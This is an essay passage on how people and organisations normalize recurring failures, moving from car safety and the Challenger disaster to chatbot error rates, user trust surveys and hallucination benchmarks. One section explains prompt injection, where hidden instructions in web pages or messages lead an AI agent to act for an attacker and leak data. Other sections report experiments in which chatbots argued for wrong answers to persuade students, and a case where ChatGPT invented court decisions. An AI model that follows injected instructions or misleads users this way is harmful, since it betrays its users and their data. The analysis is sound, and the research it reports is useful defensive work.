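Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew how to make safer. It criticised the Chevrolet Corvair in particular and objected to the industry's habit of blaming accidents entirely on drivers. In 1966 Congress passed two laws that gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles and to press the states to improve road safety. Manufacturers soon had to provide seat belts for every passenger, steering columns that absorbed the force of a crash, stronger windscreens, padded dashboards and a second braking circuit in case the first failed.

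The death rate had been rising again, from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, but then fell to 3.35 by 1980 and 1.11 by 2010. The average decline from 1966 to 2010 was 3.6% a year, only slightly faster than the 3.2% a year from 1921 to 1966. The earlier trend might have resumed without any new laws, or the older improvements may have been running out and the standards kept the decline going.

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks, since a person who expects to survive a crash has less reason to avoid one. He found no overall reduction in deaths. His critic Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarised the result as more deaths among people outside the car cancelling out the benefit to those inside.

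Suppose that 100 people inside cars and 30 pedestrians would die without the new safety equipment. The equipment halves the chance that a crash kills someone in the car, but drivers feel safer and crash 20% more often. Deaths inside cars fall from 100 to 60, pedestrian deaths rise from 30 to 36, and the total falls from 130 to 96. Drivers in this example would have to crash 62.5% more often to cancel the whole benefit. It is much easier to believe that people drive a little faster with a seat belt on than that they crash that much more often.

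Other researchers mostly found a smaller response than Peltzman had. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to support predictions, but his estimate of the laws' effect depended on a prediction of how many people would have died without them. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the equipment's protection far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his model with better data and found little or no sign of extra risk-taking.

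Peltzman no longer defends the study's numbers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still holds that people respond to any safety rule by changing their behaviour, and he points out that his critics accept this and disagree only about how much behaviour changes.

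Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), researchers at the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, studied the vehicle safety standards in force from 1968 to 2019. NHTSA estimated in its announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths, or about 16,500 a year. Collision Repair Mag reports that the agency valued the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion.

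Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, give reason to doubt that estimates of this kind are precise. They object that most research on seat belts uses crash tests or police reports of accidents. A crash test cannot show whether wearing a belt makes people drive faster. Police reports leave out everyone who avoided an accident, and cautious people are both more likely to wear belts and less likely to crash. Researchers who compare belted and unbelted drivers may therefore credit belts with lives that careful driving saved. This criticism makes the figure of 860,000 uncertain, but even if the laws' benefits were only a tenth of the agency's estimate, they would still exceed the costs.

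## How people and organisations come to accept failures as normal

Some customers know how often a product fails and choose to buy it anyway, but people can also come to accept a failure without choosing to, because it keeps happening and nothing terrible follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this the normalization of deviance. An organisation departs from its own safety standard, sees no harm, and gradually treats the departure as normal. Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

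### The O-rings on the space shuttle

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's two booster rockets against hot gas. On some flights the gas eroded the rings, which the designers had not intended. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan describes NASA's response. The first time, engineers tested the ring, thought they understood what had happened and accepted the erosion. The next launch went well. A few launches later the erosion returned, but a second ring behind the first kept the gas in. NASA waived its requirements for the rings and accepted slight erosion instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. Engineers judged the next damaged ring by this looser standard, and when the shuttle survived worse damage, they loosened it again. After 24 shuttle flights without a disaster, gas escaped through a joint on an unusually cold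 morning, and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers tried to fix the problem by adding heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and that their repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan explains why repeated warnings did not alarm them. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, which convinced the engineers that they had solved the problem. When the damage exceeded what they had come to expect, the circumstances looked so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Frequent erosion even began to look like a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

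The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that NASA had taken growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time." Vaughan denies that anyone knowingly gambled, writing that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay its schedule to study an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers could halt a launch, but they depended on information from the project teams that had judged the erosion acceptable.

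A safe flight is some evidence that the next one will be safe, so the engineers were reasonable to take past flights into account. But 24 flights are too few to rule out a serious danger. A shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would have a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely. The earlier flights also provided little evidence about a launch in the cold. Engineers warned about the temperature before the launch but did not have enough data to persuade their managers.

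After the accident, NASA promised to put safety ahead of its schedule. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a piece of insulating foam. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept it in much the same way. A few days after Columbia was lost, the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

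### Accepting a risk and getting used to it

Someone who knowingly accepts a risk compares the failure rate with a limit she has a reason for, such as the bookkeeper's tolerance threshold. If failures exceed the limit, she stops accepting the risk. An organisation that normalises a fault raises the limit to fit the latest failure, so only a disaster can exceed it.

Backblaze knows how often its drives fail, so its use of them is informed acceptance. Most purchases of the Xbox 360 after Microsoft admitted the defect were too. Cars are harder to classify, because a driver may reasonably accept a small risk in return for a useful trip, but a child he runs over never agreed to that risk. *Death and the Car* observes that society appears to have accepted road deaths in exchange for the benefits of driving, but argues that the harm is deeply unjust, especially in cities.

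Many Americans in the early 1920s did not accept these deaths. Their anger faded over the following decades, although the yearly number of deaths kept rising.

### How pedestrians came to take the blame

About three in four people who died in city traffic in the 1920s were pedestrians. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how the blame for their deaths moved from drivers to pedestrians. Around 1910, most people regarded the street as a public space where anyone could walk and children could play. They held drivers responsible for any harm they caused while going faster than a horse. Judges mostly agreed, and juries usually made the driver pay.

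The obvious remedy was to slow cars down. Police could not enforce the very low speed limits of the time, so many people called for governors, devices that stop a car from exceeding a set speed. Two in three police chiefs who answered a survey favoured them. In 1923, more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour.

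Supporters of the law bought quarter-page newspaper advertisements. Its opponents had much more money and bought full pages, warning that the law "builds a wall around the city", according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Voters rejected the law by 7 to 1, according to a local headline. The vote is partly evidence of informed acceptance, since people in Cincinnati knew about the deaths and most voters still did not want slower cars. But the campaign was very one-sided, and the children who played in the streets could not vote.

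The petition frightened the car industry, which set out to change how people thought about accidents, partly through the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was an ignorant person from the country, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Drivers were using the insult by 1909, and city safety campaigns, often with support from local car interests, spread it to the wider public. In 1921 Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, informing them that they were jaywalking. At a safety parade in New York, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T repeatedly bumped him from behind.

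The industry also wanted better newspaper coverage. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, then compiled the answers and sent back its own statistics on who was to blame. Before any forms had come back, George Graham, the car manufacturer who proposed the scheme, announced they would prove that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. In five large newspapers, Norton found 124 uses of the word in 1924, compared with 119 articles in all the years up to 1922.

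In January 1925 Los Angeles began requiring downtown pedestrians to keep to the crosswalks. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders so that bystanders would laugh at them. Other cities copied the rules.

Norton documents the industry's aims very well, but it is harder to tell how much of the change the industry caused. Drivers could clear pedestrians from a street just by going fast, and frightened parents would have kept their children off the road without any campaign. The crossing rules may also have saved lives. But if a newspaper blamed a death on jaywalking, its readers had less reason to see the death as a failure of the car or to demand slower cars.

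### Deaths per vehicle and per mile

*Normalizing accidents* (Vardi, 2012), a dissertation on public debate about traffic accidents, concludes that Americans came to regard them as a necessary evil that they had little ability or desire to eliminate. The way people counted deaths also changed. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* describes a later paper in which Vardi examined the statistics. Early reports described individual tragedies or gave the total number of deaths, as when the *Los Angeles Times* wrote in 1922, "Blame the buzzwagon for nearly 15,000 violent deaths in America last ..."

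Car makers preferred to report deaths as rates, which drew attention to improvements in safety and away from the growth of driving. In 1924 a national safety conference under Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, adopted the industry's preferred measure, deaths per vehicle. Federal agencies later used deaths per mile, partly, Vardi argues, because it made their programmes look effective. One federal update called 1992, when 39,250 people died on the roads, "a very good year for traffic safety" because the rate per mile was the lowest ever.

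Someone deciding whether to drive to work needs to know the risk per mile, while a government deciding how much driving to encourage also needs to know the total number of deaths. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did on American roads for much of the twentieth century. The same could happen with AI. If a chatbot's error rate fell from 10% to 5% while the number of questions rose from 1 billion to 10 billion, its developer could truthfully announce that it had halved the error rate, even though the number of wrong answers had risen from 100 million to 500 million.

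### Restarts, updates and warnings

Small failures can also become so routine that people stop noticing them. Someone whose computer freezes usually restarts it and carries on. This is sensible if a restart takes a minute, but they probably won't report the failure or even remember it, so nobody learns how often it happens. Since 2003 Microsoft has released most of its security patches on a fixed day each month, which helps customers plan but also makes a regular supply of security flaws look like ordinary maintenance. In *Normalization of deviance*, the programmer Dan Luu (2015) gives examples from his own career of software companies whose staff had learned to overlook problems. His examples are plausible but don't show how common the habit is.

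Chatbots come with a permanent warning. ChatGPT, for example, has long told users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The warning is accurate, but it is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. It also moves some of the blame for errors to users, much as the word "jaywalker" moved blame to pedestrians. If users rely on a false answer, the company can point out that it warned them.

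### Why rarer failures can do more harm

People tend to check a product less as it improves, and this can cancel out the improvement. For example, a bookkeeper whose program gets 5% of invoices wrong might check every invoice and catch 90% of the mistakes. In every 1,000 invoices, 5 of the 50 mistakes get past her. If the error rate then falls to 1% and she starts checking only one invoice in five, there are just 10 mistakes in every 1,000 invoices, but about 8 get past her.

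The program is now five times as reliable but causes more damage than before. Her gain per invoice falls from $6.00 to $5.60, even counting the money she saves on checks. If she had kept checking every invoice, her gain would have risen to $8.40.

An experiment with 420 students shows how a good record can make people less wary of a chatbot's errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave the students 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Many of the students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For the last discussion, the researchers chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer.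 Among students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier discussion, the chatbot talked 67% out of their correct answer if it had been right all four times before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong all four times.

Other students received no feedback, and for them the chatbot's record made no clear difference. It persuaded 38% after four right answers and 48% after four wrong ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, a chatbot that had argued for four wrong answers in a row still persuaded 89% of students on a final question they felt unsure about, even though the instructions had warned them that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Every student saw this warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

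These percentages probably overstate how often people believe a chatbot's ordinary errors, because this chatbot was trying to persuade the students. The students were also poor at working out why the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, they considered honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely.

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and a chatbot they could consult or ignore. In one well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The answer is five cents, although most people think of ten first. The researchers secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting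 one on others.

In the first study, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and, when they did, followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident (77%) than the people without a chatbot (65%).

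In another study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% for the other participants, but they still accepted more than half.

Their use of the chatbot may still have been reasonable. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that surrender "is not inherently irrational" if the system is good enough. In the first study, the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong, so people with access to it would do better on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. This counts every mistake equally, and the conclusion could change if a few mistakes were much more serious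 than the rest.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tried to rule out the possibility that people were sensibly relying on AI by offering them a model that was usually wrong. Without AI, participants said they did not know 44% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time. With AI, the figures fell to 3% and 9%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Paying participants for accuracy raised these figures only to 8% and 16%. Following this model was a mistake, but people who had found other chatbots reliable might reasonably have expected the same of this one.

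### Are AI users normalizing deviance?

Some security experts think users of AI agents are repeating NASA's mistake. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as reading email, changing files or running code. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to these agents. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge such weaknesses, yet competition pushes companies to release agents that could erase a hard drive or attack a database, according to daily.dev's summary of his essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security, and skip precautions such as limiting what an agent can reach.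 The programmer Simon Willison (2025) similarly wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection when it had not yet caused any headline-grabbing economic harm.

By early April 2026, Willison had told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in an interview that people were using AI in increasingly unsafe ways. "My prediction is that we're going to see a Challenger disaster," StationLM quotes him as saying. The interview is covered in gu-log's *Simon Willison's AI Status Report* (2026).

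In December 2025, Willison knew of no major loss from prompt injection, and four months later he was still predicting a disaster. This is consistent with his warning, because people normalize a risk during a run of successes, but it is equally consistent with the view that such attacks are less dangerous than he thinks. He gave neither a date nor an amount of damage, so his prediction would be hard to prove wrong.

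Willison himself provides some of the better evidence that habits have changed. He used to distinguish sharply between "vibe coding", in which people accept an AI's code without reading it, and professional work, in which a programmer reviews it. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) describes the "disturbing realization" that the two were converging. According to a summary by Personal Learnings, coding agents had become so reliable that he no longer reviewed every line, even in software that people were going to use. He compared this to relying on code from another team. One programmer's habits do not establish what the whole industry does, but Willison relaxed his reviews even though he understands the danger better than most users.

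He may be right to check less, since checking for rare mistakes can take more effort than it saves. But this reasoning applies only to accidental mistakes. A long run of good code is strong evidence that an agent seldom makes errors in similar work, but weak evidence about what it will do the first time an attacker gives it hidden instructions. Attackers can also wait until people trust agents with something worth stealing.

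An attacker who wants to steal data through prompt injection needs an agent that can read private information, read text from strangers and send messages out. Willison recommends removing one of these abilities, however good the agent's record. A company that adopted this rule could not loosen it after each month without an attack unless it was willing to break it openly.

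## Public use of generative AI and its measured error rates

More than a billion people now use chatbots that carry a warning that they can make mistakes. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, had 1.2 billion weekly users by 2 November 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. OpenAI's Adam Fry said the number had grown from a billion in two months. He also said people were sending ChatGPT about a fifth as many search-like queries as they sent Google, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*.

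Google's rival app, Gemini, passed a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). That figure is not comparable with a weekly count, because it includes anyone who opened Gemini once that month. A weekly count is better evidence of habit, as 林 (2026) notes in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, a Taiwanese news report.

### Comparison with the PC and the internet

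Every quarter since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI, at work or elsewhere. The share who do rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026). Over the same period, the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45% (St. Louis Fed, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026).

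Bick, Blandin and Deming's first results, from 2024, drew attention for comparing generative AI with earlier technologies. Nearly 40% of adults had used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The newest edition, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), puts the figure for late 2024 at 45% and reaches the same conclusion. People adopted generative AI faster than the PC at work, and when home use is included, it outpaced both the PC and the internet by an even wider margin.

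The comparison starts from the first mass-market product of each kind, which for generative AI is ChatGPT. Starting from GPT-3, which a few people were using in 2020, would make adoption look slower. ChatGPT was also much cheaper to adopt. An early PC was a major purchase, and a household that wanted the internet needed a computer and usually a paid connection. ChatGPT was a free website that people could open on devices they already owned. Because they had almost nothing to lose by trying it, its rapid spread doesn't show that its users were more tolerant of errors than the first PC owners.

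The main figure includes people who use a chatbot only twice a year. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. Workers used it during somewhere between 1% and 7% of all working hours and reported time savings equal to 1.4% of hours worked.

### What people say about trust

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 American adults by phone. It found that 51% used AI for research, up from 37% in April 2025, and that the share who had never used AI had dropped from 33% to 27%. Only 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76% trusted it only sometimes or hardly ever.

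The Decoder reported that trust in AI was virtually unchanged since April 2025, despite some headlines about falling trust, including its own, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. However, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar change, from 31% to 39%. Gallup's figure is probably lower because its respondents could also say that AI does equal harm and good, and 52% of them did. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Trust in businesses is different from trust in a chatbot's answers, since a person may expect companies to use AI to cut jobs and still believe a chatbot's advice on removing a wine stain.

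Surveys about trust in information from AI get quite different answers depending on the wording. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found in November 2025 that 5% of adults had a lot of trust in such information, 45% had some, 31% had not much and 19% had none. The half with at least some trust is much higher than Quinnipiac's 21%, but someone who trusts AI "sometimes" could easily tell NORC that she has some trust in it. beSpacific's *How many Americans are using AI and how?* reports a still lower figure from a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, which found that 35% of households used AI to find information and 14% of people trusted that information.

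Trust in AI is higher among people who use it more. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in it, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. Its survey measured trust only once, so it can't show whether use creates trust or people who already trust AI are more likely to use it.

According to NORC, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, and the share who used it daily rose from about 14% to 21%. If people who changed how often they used AI had adopted the typical trust of their new group, the share with at least some trust should have risen roughly from 43% to 51%. Quinnipiac asked about trust twice, over a slightly longer period, and found no rise. It set a stricter standard than NORC, so it could have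 missed a small increase in mild trust, but the result fits better with many of the new users remaining wary.

Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* found that two in three users agreed with the statement in its title. However, most people familiar with AI trusted it to be accurate, and 89% trusted it to be fast. They trusted it least with their privacy, so some of the distrust in these surveys may have little to do with wrong answers.

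### Google's AI Overviews

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-generated answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search results. According to Google, they reached more than 2.5 billion people by May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure their accuracy. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. On 4,326 searches, the answers were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3 (*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the Times article).

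In the test, Google was asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him, but stated that there was no record of his induction. Outside the test, a man in Toronto searched for the date of Hulk Hogan's death. The AI Overview stated that there were no credible reports that Hogan had died, directly above a news headline about his death.

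Google replied that the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that its questions are unlike people's real searches, and that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

The objection about real searches is the strongest. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI had chosen questions that at least one AI model got wrong, so they are harder than most of what people type into Google. Ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no AI Overview appeared, so the test may include questions for which Google would often have shown only its normal results.

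The other two objections matter less. Mistakes in the answer key probably made Google look slightly worse than it was, and Oumi checked its AI graders by hand and adjusted for their errors. Both rounds used the same questions, so flaws in them are unlikely to explain the improvement between October and February.

The newspaper's most striking figure is less reliable. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If 9% of them led to a false answer, there would be about 51 million false answers an hour. But this calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that everyday searches are as difficult as SimpleQA's questions.

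Oumi also did not test what users would have found without the AI. Web pages contain errors too, and a hurried reader can misread a correct one, so a 9% failure rate might be better or worse than that of ordinary searching.

The answers became harder to check as they became more accurate. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, so users who checked would have had to look elsewhere more often. By following the links alone, they could have confirmed about 54% of all answers in October (63% of 85%) but only about 40% in February (44% of 91%).

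AI Overviews are also easy to manipulate. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. A day later, Google listed him as the profession's leading hot-dog eater. Google said that such examples mostly come from unrealistic searches. That is fair in this case, since hardly anyone would look this up, but a seller of dubious medicines could use the same trick on a question that people do ask.

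### Accuracy and guessing on AA-Omniscience

Tests that report only the share of correct answers score a chatbot the same for guessing wrong as for answering "I don't know," although a user would usually much prefer the second response. The testing company Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to distinguish the two. It tests factual recall in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and allows models to decline to answer.

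Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. The net score, or index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can range from −100 to 100.

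Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 60%, and its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 50. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right were answered wrongly rather than declined. One in seven of the answers it gave is false (10 out of 70), though people often misread a hallucination rate of 25% as meaning that a quarter are.

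At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Two Anthropic models came next, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. But Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The definitions make it possible to work out how the first and third of these models differ:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
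| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. When it lacked the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Excluding partial answers, about 76% of Fable's answers were correct, compared with about 93% of Carbon's.

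Whether Fable or Carbon is more useful depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth $10 to a user and getting no answer is worth nothing, Fable is the better choice as long as a wrong answer costs her less than about $5. This might be true for someone who wants help with a crossword, because she will soon notice if the word doesn't fit. Carbon is the better choice for someone who has to rely on the answer.

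The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%, but a model that refused every question would score 0%. The scores are also weak evidence of how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Chatbots that can search the web are also usually more accurate than those that rely on memory. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, and the company said AI Overviews did better because they draw on search results.

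### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, but there is no such pattern to a stranger's birthday. If the date appears at most once in the training text, the model has little basis for telling it from any other date, yet a sentence about a birthday normally continues with a date.

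Developers then refine the model and compare it with its rivals on standard tests. Most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so over thousands of such questions it outscores a model that says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

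They propose penalising errors and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p). That is positive only if p is above 75%, so below that level the model does better to decline. The net score on AA-Omniscience works the same way but deducts only one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely than not to be right.

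Some of this has changed since 2025. AA-Omniscience rewards models for declining to answer, and in its version of a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Some models now guess much less. The hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3, according to The Decoder, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% shows that a model can have broad knowledge and still decline to guess. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, so not every leading developer has achieved this, or perhaps not every developer has made it a priority. A company that wants to advertise the most accurate model still has a reason to let it guess.

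### Why people use answers they distrust

Chatbots are evidence against the broad claim that nobody will deploy an AI system known to be unreliable. Their use keeps growing even though their developers publish warnings and most people say they trust the answers only some of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on why people use chatbots, since several possible reasons have little to do with tolerating errors.

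Many people who use generative AI never chose to. Google shows AI Overviews to people who only wanted to search the web, and 60% of American adults now read such summaries, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. The 2.5 billion users of AI Overviews are therefore very weak evidence that people accept a 9% error rate. Gemini is a mixed case because Google builds it into Android phones and the Chrome browser, where 林 notes that people come across it without downloading anything. Most people who use ChatGPT have to open it themselves, so its 1.2 billion weekly users are much better evidence of choice.

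Free access also encourages use. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* credits advertising with supporting the free version for its more than a billion weekly users. Free access explains why people try a product, but it explains less well why they return every week, because a useless answer still wastes their time. Evidence from paying users would be more informative, particularly if it showed how many cancel after a serious mistake.

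The share of AI Overviews answers containing errors fell from 15% to 9% in four months, and users may tolerate today's errors because they expect fewer next year. But if lower error rates were drawing people in, trust in the answers should have risen along with use, and in Quinnipiac's polls it did not. People may simply not notice the improvement, since someone who asks ten questions a week would see one or two errors before it and about one after.

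The St. Louis Fed reports that workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. They may have learned which tasks it does well, in which case they encounter a lower failure rate than benchmarks measure. They may also have been more enthusiastic from the start. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same people over time and recording the errors they encounter.

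People who distrust AI could still reasonably use it often if they checked its answers. Only 29% of the users in Ipsos' survey said that they skip checking because they trust the AI, but the other 71% don't necessarily check, since people can also skip it because they are busy or don't care. People's behavior suggests less checking than their survey answers do. When Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked a link inside an AI summary on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers. Some users surely do check important answers in other ways, but checking this rare can't account for much of the everyday use.

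The remaining explanation, that the stakes are low, has the best support. OpenAI and Deming studied 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and found that 77% were requests for information, practical guidance or help with writing, according to Tech Digest. In many of these tasks, a mistake does little harm or is easy to spot, such as a clumsy sentence in an email. Fewer people use chatbots for more sensitive purposes. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 13% got news from chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support.

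One in five adults in Quinnipiac's poll had sought medical advice from AI. About the same share said they could usually trust its information, though they may not be the same people. A question about a sore throat carries less risk than one about chest pain, and the polls don't record which kind people asked or whether they also saw a doctor.

Work provides a better test because researchers can compare tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they used AI for. They compared the results with earlier predictions of which jobs AI could help with. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants used it far less than predicted (16.8% against 61%). Use was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance.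 This is what one would expect from the tolerance threshold, since mistakes in these tasks can do serious harm. But the same tasks often involve private records, and employers may forbid AI for that reason alone. Isolating the effect of errors would require comparing tasks that have the same privacy rules but differ in how much harm a mistake can do.

The survey also shows that a failure rate alone does little to determine whether people use AI. People who do the same task with the same chatbot face much the same risk of error, yet they often differ on whether to use it. Fewer than 3% of the tasks that Bick and colleagues studied had at least half of workers using AI, and no task had more than 70%. High stakes don't always deter people either. Workers used AI to research laws and legal precedents more than predicted, although an invented precedent can have serious consequences for a lawyer.

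## Error-prone AI in law, programming and medicine

Lawyers, programmers and doctors can lose far more from an AI's mistake than someone who wants help with an email. All three professions have had well-publicised AI failures, some of which led to fines or lost data. If serious errors drive users away, AI use in these fields should have fallen.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. They cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned these cases, the two stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI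 Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, Castel fined them mainly because they had failed to check the cases and then refused to admit the mistake.

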